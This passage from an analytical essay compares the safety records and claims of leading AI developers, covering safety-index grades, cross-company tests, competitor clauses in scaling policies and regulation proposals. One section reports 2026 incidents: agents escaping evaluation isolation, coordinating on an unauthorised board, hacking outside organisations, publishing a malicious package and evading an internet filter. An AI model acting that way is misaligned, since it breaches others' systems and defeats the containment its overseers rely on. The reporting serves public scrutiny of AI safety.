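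That study lasted two weeks, far too short to observe cancer. The FDA also relied on long-term evidence about Swedish snus, a moist tobacco held under the lip, because it reaches the body in the same way as nicotine pouches and people use it similarly. The agency found that some smokers had switched completely to pouches, though many people used both pouches and cigarettes. In 2025, 1.7% of American middle and high school students reported current use of nicotine pouches. The agency judged that the benefit to smokers who switched outweighed the risk to young people and other non-users.

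An AI developer that claims to be safer needs to show that its model harms fewer of its own customers. It also needs evidence about its effect on everyone, including whether it speeds up rivals or adds a dangerous system instead of displacing one. Askell and colleagues point out that markets reward only the safety buyers can see, which is a reason not to accept the first kind of evidence in place of the second.

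Several other provisions would work well for AI. An applicant must submit all its research on the product's health effects, including unfavourable results. The FDA can require the applicant to compare its product with a representative one, such as the average of the three leading brands, so it can't pick the worst competitor. The order for ZYN expires after five years, and FDA (2026) says it may withdraw permission earlier if, for example, many more young people take up the product. The law also requires withdrawal if changes to the products in the comparison make the claim invalid. Under the same rule, an AI company would lose its claim when its rivals caught up.

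Tobacco is a weaker precedent for the evidence itself. Researchers have decades of data on deaths from cigarettes, but nobody has such a record for AGI. Long-term data on ZYN itself are also missing, according to ConsultantLive, but the long history of snus can help fill that gap. A new kind of AI has no such counterpart. Unlike a nicotine pouch, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and its developer may replace it with a much stronger version within months.

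A nicotine pouch mostly harms the people who buy it, but an AI catastrophe could kill people who never used the product, perhaps before the company released it. The FDA can also withdraw an order it issued by mistake, while nobody could undo an extinction. These differences make safety claims about AI both harder and more important to prove.

Section 911 governs what a company may claim. The FDA had already authorised the sale of ZYN under a separate procedure in January 2025. AI developers that use the competitor-baseline argument want a comparison with rivals to justify building at all, which is a much more consequential use of the claim than advertising.

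### What to ask for when a decision can't wait

ZYN's maker applied in April 2024 and got its order 26 months later. A frontier developer would replace its model several times during a review that long. A founder who thinks a reckless company is two years from AGI can't spend those two years proving that he would be safer. A secretive company could also prevent its rivals from meeting the full standard, since nobody can prove they are safer than a company that refuses to let evaluators in. Like Saunders's tenfold margin, the standard would put honest developers at a disadvantage.

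These reasons justify acting on incomplete evidence, but not describing it as complete. Section 911 has a weaker rule for cases where the long-term evidence can't yet exist. A company may say that its product contains less of a harmful substance, or exposes users to less of it, if the reduction is substantial and the available science shows that a reduction in disease is reasonably likely. The company must test how consumers understand the claim, to show that it won't mislead them into thinking the product has been proved less harmful. The order allowing the claim lasts at most five years, and the decision still takes into account the expected benefit to the whole population.

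An AI developer could make a similarly narrow claim. It could report that its model exceeded its authority less often than a named rival's in the same public test on the same date, without calling itself the safer company. Outside evaluators can run such a test on any publicly available model, even if the rival won't cooperate. They could also publish an estimate of how often each model recognised that it was being tested.

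Under this weaker standard, a developer would have to state its assumptions about catastrophic risk and about how its rivals would have behaved without it, so that others could challenge them. It wouldn't have to put a number on the risk or prove what its rivals would have done. It would still have to publish unfavourable results, describe how it uses its models internally and name the findings that would make it stop. Most of this takes weeks, and a company still being founded can name those findings before it trains anything.

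The standard of evidence should also rise with what the claim is used to justify. A bank choosing a chatbot can reasonably rely on a few good tests for data leaks, because it can switch suppliers if it chose badly. A company that cites its safety as a reason to build something that might kill everyone needs much stronger evidence. If it can't wait for that evidence, it should withdraw the claim after a few months unless new measurements support it, and accept restrictions that don't depend on whether it is right about its rivals.

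## What comparisons of the leading developers have found

The broadest ranking of AI developers, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), mainly grades what companies disclose about themselves. It came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Its staff gathered company documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it.

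### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

Seven outside experts graded the companies. One was Stuart Russell, whom Musk's lawyers had wanted to testify about extinction. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains. Each expert graded the domains they knew best from A to F against a fixed standard, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, so a company's openness counts as much as its plans for preventing extinction. The table shows the overall grades and those for four of the six domains.

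| Developer | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
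| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F |

Some of the overall scores fell just short of a higher letter grade. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02, though one passage of the Index gives the company a C+. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-.

The existential safety category covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models it uses internally, its safety research and its help for outside researchers. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". They ranked these companies above the rest for their research and their support of others' work. A D+ in this category mostly reflects research, since none of the three has a convincing plan. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

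Companies across the industry had the same gaps in risk assessment. None had run controlled experiments on how much the flagship models in the Index help people cause harm, and almost none had an independent expert review its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, reporting that the testing finished after a period of broad use inside the company. The other companies may have done better or worse, since they didn't disclose this information.

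The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It also can't assess how well they protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish this information. One indicator records whether a company completed the institute's own survey. A careful but secretive company would therefore get a poor grade, while one that discloses more might get a better grade than it deserves.

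Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. If those concerns made them equally strict with every company, that would lower all the grades without changing the ranking. But companies score higher on one indicator if their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, which puts Mistral at a disadvantage because its chief executive doesn't believe in AGI.

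Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-source developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral has a point, because one indicator measures whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards by further training, and this is very hard to prevent once the weights are public. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, and Mistral had published neither.

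The rankings at the top have been stable. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published a year earlier, Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. Anthropic's score has hardly changed since, and its lead over OpenAI has shrunk from 0.54 to 0.38. xAI fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The indicators and the panel changed slightly in between. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the 0.38 gap is larger than the disagreement among reviewers.

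One of those reviewers raised the possibility of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives when the products differ only marginally on the largest risks.

### Tests of several companies' models

The Index includes some data on models' behaviour, which is harder to embellish than a policy. Its current harms domain uses four sets of public tests, which cover such things as whether models refuse dangerous requests, stay honest under pressure and resist attempts to misuse them. Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest results, and Alibaba Cloud did better than the reviewers expected. Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse. But the reviewers compared passing these tests to showing "basic functionality", and several stressed that companies with good scores also had products implicated in serious harm.

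In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was about as well aligned as its own models, or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more likely to help simulated users with dangerous projects.

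OpenAI's results were just as mixed. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted some attempts to talk them out of their safeguards less well than o3 did. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions designed to provoke false statements, while OpenAI's models answered far more of them and got more wrong. A lawyer checking a citation might prefer a refusal, but someone who needs a quick answer in an emergency might not.

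This exchange was a useful precedent because each company had a reason to look hard for the other's faults, yet each published results favorable to its rival. The results didn't show either company to be safer. Each company knew its own models better and had built its tests around them, so the comparison wasn't controlled. Both have since replaced every model involved, so the results don't cover their current models.

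In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported on 122 runs in which it recorded 17 unsanctioned actions on the internet by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't compare these totals without knowing how many runs each model had.

Mythos acted without permission 17 times and Sol twice, but their rates depend on how many runs each model had and how the actions were spread across them. If the runs were divided equally and each action happened in a separate run, Mythos would have acted without permission in 28% of its 61 runs and Sol in 3%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. If Mythos had 110 runs and Sol 12, the rates would be 15% and 17%. They would be equal if Mythos had eight and a half times as many runs as Sol. A single run could also contain several such actions. If Mythos took all 17 in two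 runs and Sol took its two in separate runs, each model would have acted without permission in two runs.

### When agents broke into other people's systems

In 2026, leading developers' agents got out of the closed environments meant to contain them and hacked outside websites, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). The article reports that agents also interacted with American government websites in unexpected ways.

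The largest known case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

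Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, which ran on 15 systems. By 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth incident. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

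| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: three organisations | OpenAI: outside chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | 11–13 July | From April | 20 September |
| Scale | About 700 agents, one company | Three models, three organisations; malicious package on 15 systems | One agent, one chatbot |
| Cause | Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got past their isolation | Misconfigured evaluations | Agent evaded an internet filter during training |
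| Time to detection | OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended | No more than about four months after the first breach | Within five days |
| Disclosure | By Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI's full report on 26 August | By Anthropic on 30 July | By OpenAI, by 25 September |

Anthropic has the worse record here by number of organisations breached, but OpenAI's is worse by number of agents taking part. These counts can't be converted to rates, because neither company has published how many agents it ran and for how long.

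The way the incidents came to light also distorts the count. Hugging Face noticed a break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. At least one of Anthropic's breaches went undisclosed for three months or more. A small intrusion that the victim doesn't notice is counted only if the developer looks for it and admits it. We also can't tell from these disclosures how often agents from Google or Meta have done the same.

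Investigators could estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two separate searches. Suppose a developer finds ten incidents in its logs and outside victims report five, two of which the developer also found. The developer found two-fifths of the incidents that victims reported. If it found the same share of all incidents, there were about 25 in total. This estimate is likely to be too low, because big incidents are easier for both the developer and the victims to notice. Still, it would be a better way to compare companies than relying on their announcements.

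In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic first said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and weren't evidence of misaligned goals. Misconfiguration can explain how the agents reached real systems but not why they attacked them, though an agent told to hack a practice target might not have known that the target was real.

The companies compare differently on harm from released products. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for current harms, and reviewers cited reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. They also cited a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over child safety and lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's chatbot had contributed to a suicide. The claims in the lawsuits are allegations, and none of these examples is adjusted for how many people use each product.

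Anthropic received the highest grade in this domain, a B-, despite criticism of its military work. Reviewers raised a reported link between its models and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the reported use didn't cross the company's red lines because a person had made the final decision. He may have described the company's rules accurately, but Anthropic still couldn't say how much its product had contributed to the strike.

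### Costly acts and broken promises

A developer can also show how much it cares about safety by what it gives up. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin made nine points about Anthropic in a list that thezvi reproduces. Four were about its pace: Anthropic had a team designing its own chips, had deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on speeding up AI research, and said Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks.

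Calvin also objected that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and that a second, weaker safety framework placed no binding limits on how the company uses models internally. The other three points concerned the letter to Congress, the remark about doing safety from second place, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law.

Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the last three better. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and said the first four were ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. The timing means he didn't go back on that call, but it doesn't show that the activities were safe, since a deal signed before September still buys computing power that the company will use afterwards.

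Amodei answered with a list of eight things that he said had lost Anthropic money or political support. The most relevant to catastrophic risk is the delay of its Mythos models. Anthropic had them in February but didn't make them generally available until June, and meanwhile offered them to selected partners for defending computer systems. Amodei thinks Anthropic gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing this. He also cited strict blocks on biology questions, support for California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and an essay arguing that governments should be able to block model releases.

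Other items show that Anthropic is willing to lose money, but they are less relevant to catastrophic risk. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, including those that operate through third countries. It also supports limits on chip exports to China. Amodei says this position has caused trouble with business partners, but the limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

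The dispute with the Pentagon harmed Anthropic more obviously, and few companies would choose such harm for publicity. Fortune (2026) reports that the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which restricted the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors, and that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later rejected the company's petition to change this.

thezvi agrees that these choices came at substantial cost, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several cases. That makes them weaker evidence of what the company would do when it had a free choice. Holding a model back from customers also doesn't keep a company from using it on its own research, which is why Calvin's point about internal use matters.

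The draft bill shows how hard it can be to judge a company's intentions from one act. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company wanted Congress to override state law only if it set a very strong national standard, and he promised clearer language about which powers states would keep. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the draft did not set such a standard, and that circulating it signalled what Anthropic would accept. Cimino's best defence is that negotiators have to offer members of Congress something they might pass, and that some of Amodei's newer ideas weren't ready to be put into law.

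Anthropic has also apologised for initially hiding from users when certain safeguards were being applied in its model Fable 5, released in June. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize". The episode fits poorly with the company's reputation for transparency, though the company hid the use of a safeguard, not the lack of one.

OpenAI can also point to sacrifices. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After the September incident it said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. Reuters then reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal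 tests.

These pauses probably hurt OpenAI's business a good deal, since it was preparing to sell shares and its rivals were still releasing models. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, cited the latest pause to the Associated Press as evidence that safety starts with what companies do themselves. But the training pauses came after OpenAI's agents had got out, so they are better evidence of how it responds to an accident than of how well it prevents one. The shelved release is more impressive, because OpenAI found that fault in a test before customers got the model.

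Anthropic also paused work, saying on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Length alone is a poor way to compare these pauses, because a company that stops one kind of training for two months might give up less than one that stops everything for two weeks. Neither developer has published how much it gave up.

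Spending is no easier to compare. Anthropic's figure of about 6% is the share of its research computing that went to safety in one sample week. OpenAI's best-known figure is a July 2023 promise that, over four years, it would give 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team said it had never received the promised share.

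The two percentages can't show which company devotes more computing to safety today, because they have different denominators. Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research computing, so if research accounted for half of the company's computing, it would be 3% of the total. OpenAI's 20% is a share of the computing it had in 2023, spread over four years, which would be a small share of what it has now. Anthropic was also reporting computing it had already used, while OpenAI was making a promise that it apparently didn't keep.

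### The MisAnthropic statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a short attack on Anthropic's reputation on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It says the company uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

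Mint reports that Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic had told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, complained that the company was boasting to investors about the same process it warned could end in human extinction.

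At least 80 people had signed by then, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Other signatories included Holly Elmore; Christopher Kutz, whose account of complicity would hold a company partly responsible for a race it joins; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the press that members of the coalition disagreed on almost everything else.

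Such a broad coalition is a weaker endorsement than it looks, because its members had different reasons for signing. In *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Dellinger (2026) considers the statement's wording vague enough for nearly anyone to sign. Verdon, for instance, worries that Anthropic will use regulation to impose safety requirements on everyone else, while Elmore wants AI development to stop. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI but left in 2025 to invest in safety research. The researcher Nathan Lambert agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong to sign.

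Hendrycks said that numerous safety groups privately agreed with the statement but stayed off the list because they feared losing funding or their relationship with Anthropic. Outsiders can't check that claim. If it is true, the list understates support among the people who know the company best.

The statement doesn't claim that another developer is safer. Its website says Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and singles Anthropic out because it presents itself as a safety company. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the statement criticises the company's stance and doesn't test its models. The statement is therefore compatible with the Safety Index, which ranked Anthropic first but gave it a D+ for existential safety. Tegmark, who signed the statement, chairs the institute that publishes the Index, and David Krueger, another signatory, is one of its seven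 reviewers.

Anthropic didn't immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The closest it had come to an answer was in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned, when a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei defended the company's wider record and called harsh criticism of companies as large as his a healthy feature of a free society.

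Anthropic could add that its argument about rivals requires it only to be safer than they are, not to be safe. That answers the statement's conclusion but not its complaint about branding, since an investor or job applicant who hears that Anthropic is the safety company may well assume it is safe. In October, thezvi wrote that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

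### How large the supported differences are

The best-supported difference is in disclosed safety practice, between the three leaders of the Index and most of the companies below them. Google DeepMind, in third place, is 0.69 points ahead of Meta and 1.36 ahead of xAI. Its lead over Meta is nearly twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The three leaders have published safety frameworks, tested their models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders test them. DeepSeek and Mistral offered the reviewers little or nothing to assess. Some of that gap must come from secrecy, but a company can't expect others to rely on safeguards it keeps secret.

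Anthropic's letter grades in the Index are higher than OpenAI's in four domains. It leads by a full grade point in governance, 0.7 in current harms, 0.6 in information sharing and 0.4 in safety frameworks. Governance, which covers company structure and protections for whistleblowers, therefore accounts for more than a third of its lead. The two companies have the same grades in risk assessment and existential safety, the domains most closely related to catastrophe, though the Index ranks OpenAI slightly ahead in risk assessment.

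The evidence behind these grades also predates the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's disclosures and OpenAI's pauses. If the next panel cut OpenAI's grade for current harms by a full point and changed nothing else, Anthropic's overall lead would grow by only 0.17 points. If it also cut Anthropic's grade in that category by a full point for its own breaches, the lead wouldn't change.

Tests of model behavior support ranking Anthropic and OpenAI at the top and Mistral and DeepSeek at the bottom, but only for the kinds of misuse and dishonesty that public benchmarks cover. They don't establish whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models behave better. The incidents don't establish this either, because their rates are unknown.

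None of these comparisons includes a numerical estimate of catastrophic risk for any developer. A founder may be right that his company would carry a 15% risk where a rival would carry 30%, but he can't derive either figure, or the ratio between them, from grades of C+ and C.

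## Safety policies and pledges that depend on what rivals do

Nobody can yet say how much more dangerous one leading developer is than another. A founder who distrusts Google uses that comparison to explain why a new company should exist, and several leading developers have also written it into their safety policies, where it helps determine which precautions they keep.

### Clauses about competitors

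Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a footnote saying it might also lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, because doing so would add little to a risk that already existed. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the American government to act.

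Google DeepMind and Meta published similar clauses in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that some precautions benefit society much less unless every relevant developer takes them, and that its own adoption might depend on what the others did. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, meaning one that attackers couldn't carry out with existing tools. By that test, a dangerous model can become acceptable because a rival has released an equally dangerous one, even though neither model has become safer.

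OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only after rigorously confirming that the risks had changed, and it would have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2025).

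The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks when several companies apply it separately. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1% to 5%, and OpenAI would add another half point by relaxing one of its safeguards. OpenAI could reasonably call that a small addition. But if four companies reason this way and each adds half a point, they add 2 points in total, half as much as the careless release did.

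OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, that nothing in the framework guarantees that OpenAI will carry out any mitigation. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with critical cybersecurity capabilities on 1 September, it still referred readers to the 2025 version, in *Path to Astra*.

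Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had kept the original promise to hold dangerous models back until adequate safeguards were ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's promise to pause on its own and added an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

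Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon, for example, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons. Its much stricter recommendation for the industry is that even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get past a model's safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. Meeting that standard would probably require security good enough to stop most operations by the world's best state hackers.

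Anthropic's defenders can point out that it gave up a promise about the future but, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, believes that the old strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the result an abandonment of many earlier commitments and notes that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made them.

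The appendix on competitors covers three situations:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
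- If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

The promises to delay apply only to models that Anthropic calls highly capable. Roughly, a model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has helped double the pace of AI progress and further acceleration is likely. Anthropic's models could do a great deal of damage before either condition is met.

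The competitor-baseline argument describes a situation in which a careless rival is close behind, which is not one of the three situations. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic changed the policy to prepare for a race in which the least careful developers set the pace after a careful one stops, but it concedes that this danger "has not yet arisen".

### How matching a rival can lower everyone's safeguards

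Suppose three developers have safeguards at levels 10, 8 and 6, where a higher number is safer, and each may match the laxest of its rivals. The two more careful developers can drop to 6. If the third slips to 5 because it is short of money or in a hurry, the others may follow. If the third then recovers, the others can stay at 5, because the rule permits a company to match a weaker rival but doesn't require it to match a stronger one.

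OpenAI's clause would stop the decline in safeguards sooner, because a developer using it must keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. If a one-point margin is enough, the two more careful developers could lower theirs only to 7, and the third couldn't use the clause because it has no weaker rival.

That protection depends on each company measuring its own safeguards correctly. Suppose each developer sees its rivals accurately but overrates its own safeguards by two points, perhaps because it counts precautions it has planned but not finished. The developer at 10 drops to 5, believing it is at 7 and so one point above the laxest rival. The developer at 8 then drops to 4, believing it is at 6. The third drops to 3, believing it is at 5. All three have unknowingly broken the rule, and safety levels can start falling again. An outside check on the measurements would prevent this, as would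 a margin wider than the companies' errors.

Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards would tend to strengthen safeguards instead. If every developer made it, the one at level 6 would have to try to reach level 10 wherever the cost was similar. But it could keep releasing models at level 6 while it tried, and it could decide that the cost was too high.

Amodei also relies on pressure from outside the policy, in this case from job candidates. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and recruits can reward only the practices they know about, but the pressure is real and could lead a company to strengthen safeguards it had weakened.

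Nobody has shown that tying safety policies to rivals' behavior has lowered the safeguards on an actual model. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra, and Anthropic kept its existing ones when it changed its policy. But the companies' promises have clearly loosened. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally because of what its competitors might do, and any competitor that wanted to make a similar pledge now would have one fewer company to make it with.

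### When a lone pause helps the less careful

The companies reply that a developer that stops alone lets rivals who care less about safety take the lead. Anthropic adds that it would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether they are right depends on how far behind a pause would leave a developer and on whether it matters who builds advanced AI first.

In the earlier example, one developer's system has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30% risk. If only the first system built matters, and each developer has an even chance of building it, the total risk is 22.5%. If the safer developer could cut its own risk to 10% by pausing, but the pause reduced its chance of being first to 20%, the total would rise to 26%, and the companies' reply would be correct. If it still had a 45% chance after pausing, the total would fall to 21%. In this example, pausing lowers the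 total risk as long as the safer developer's chance of being first stays above 37.5%.

The answer changes if each system poses an independent risk, regardless of which comes first. The combined risk is then about 40% without the pause and 37% with it, no matter how far the developer falls behind. The pause could still increase the risk if the developer lost the influence that was keeping its rival careful.

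The reply is therefore strongest against a long pause in a close race, when the rival really is more dangerous and neither the rival nor any government would respond to the developer's example. It is much weaker against short pauses. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and OpenAI was still one of the leading developers afterwards.

The reply also hardly applies to safeguards that take no time. A company can't justify answering questions about how to make a virus more lethal by saying that it would otherwise lose its place at the frontier. OpenAI's clause needs a different defence, which is that a safeguard achieves less when attackers can use the rival's model instead. That may be true, but attackers don't always find the most permissive model, and a second unguarded model may help them where the first fails.

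### What a consistent developer would accept

A developer that justifies building frontier AI on the grounds that it is safer than its rivals has to accept the same argument from others in the same position. It should therefore be willing to give way to a safer rival. It should also want rules that bind its competitors, since it complains that they are careless, and it should let an outsider judge who is safer, because every developer would choose itself.

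In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged to help a careful, like-minded project that was close to AGI instead of competing with it. This pledge comes closest to a promise to let a rival go first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing applies only to a project that is careful, shares OpenAI's values and is close enough to building AGI. The project doesn't have to be safer than OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether it meets these conditions. If OpenAI doubts a rival on any of them, it can keep competing without breaking the promise. Altman said in November 2026 that he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe, which would be reason enough. By December 2026, the promise had had no visible effect on whom OpenAI competed with.

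If every developer adopted the clause and applied it honestly, the race would end when one careful project came close to AGI and the others joined it. That would also leave a single organisation in control, as OpenAI's founders feared Google would be. Under a stricter version, each developer would give way to whichever one an independent body found safest, provided that developer accepted limits on its power.

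Anthropic's appendix requires it to improve its precautions when its rivals have stronger ones. It can keep competing while it does so, unless the models are highly capable. This rule is reasonable for a company that can improve quickly, but it never requires Anthropic to leave the work to someone else.

Both companies are more willing to accept rules that bind everyone. In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to be able to block dangerous AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic also writes in its scaling policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are good enough. By November Amodei was proposing a law with five parts:

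- risk assessments that also cover training and use inside the company
- testing and auditing by government agencies or authorised third parties with the power to block a model
- embedded evaluators
- a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can build its own successor without human involvement
- regulators' power to stop the training or release of models above certain capability levels if they lack matching safeguards

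The details come from La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

On 30 November, OpenAI made its own proposal to limit how much more intelligent than people AI systems may become. The limits could rise as safety and human abilities improve. Before passing each new threshold of capability, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, starting with proof that they could monitor their systems. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than risk humanity's control of its future, and that it asked other laboratories to adopt the same principle. OpenAI said shared thresholds would keep careful companies from losing out commercially.

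OpenAI suggested perplexity as the nearest thing to an IQ score for AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. A shared number would make a limit easier to check. But developers compute perplexity on chosen texts, and a company could train a model to do worse on those texts without weakening its other abilities. OpenAI says it would combine perplexity with other tests.

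A developer that agrees to be judged by others can still try to influence what they examine. Karpf thinks we should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports audited risk reports but can't see how to specify them so that they would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google if they decided to. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one framework for complying with Californian law and another for its own decisions. These are good reasons for a regulator to write its own tests, but they don't show that either company is insincere about wanting a regulator.

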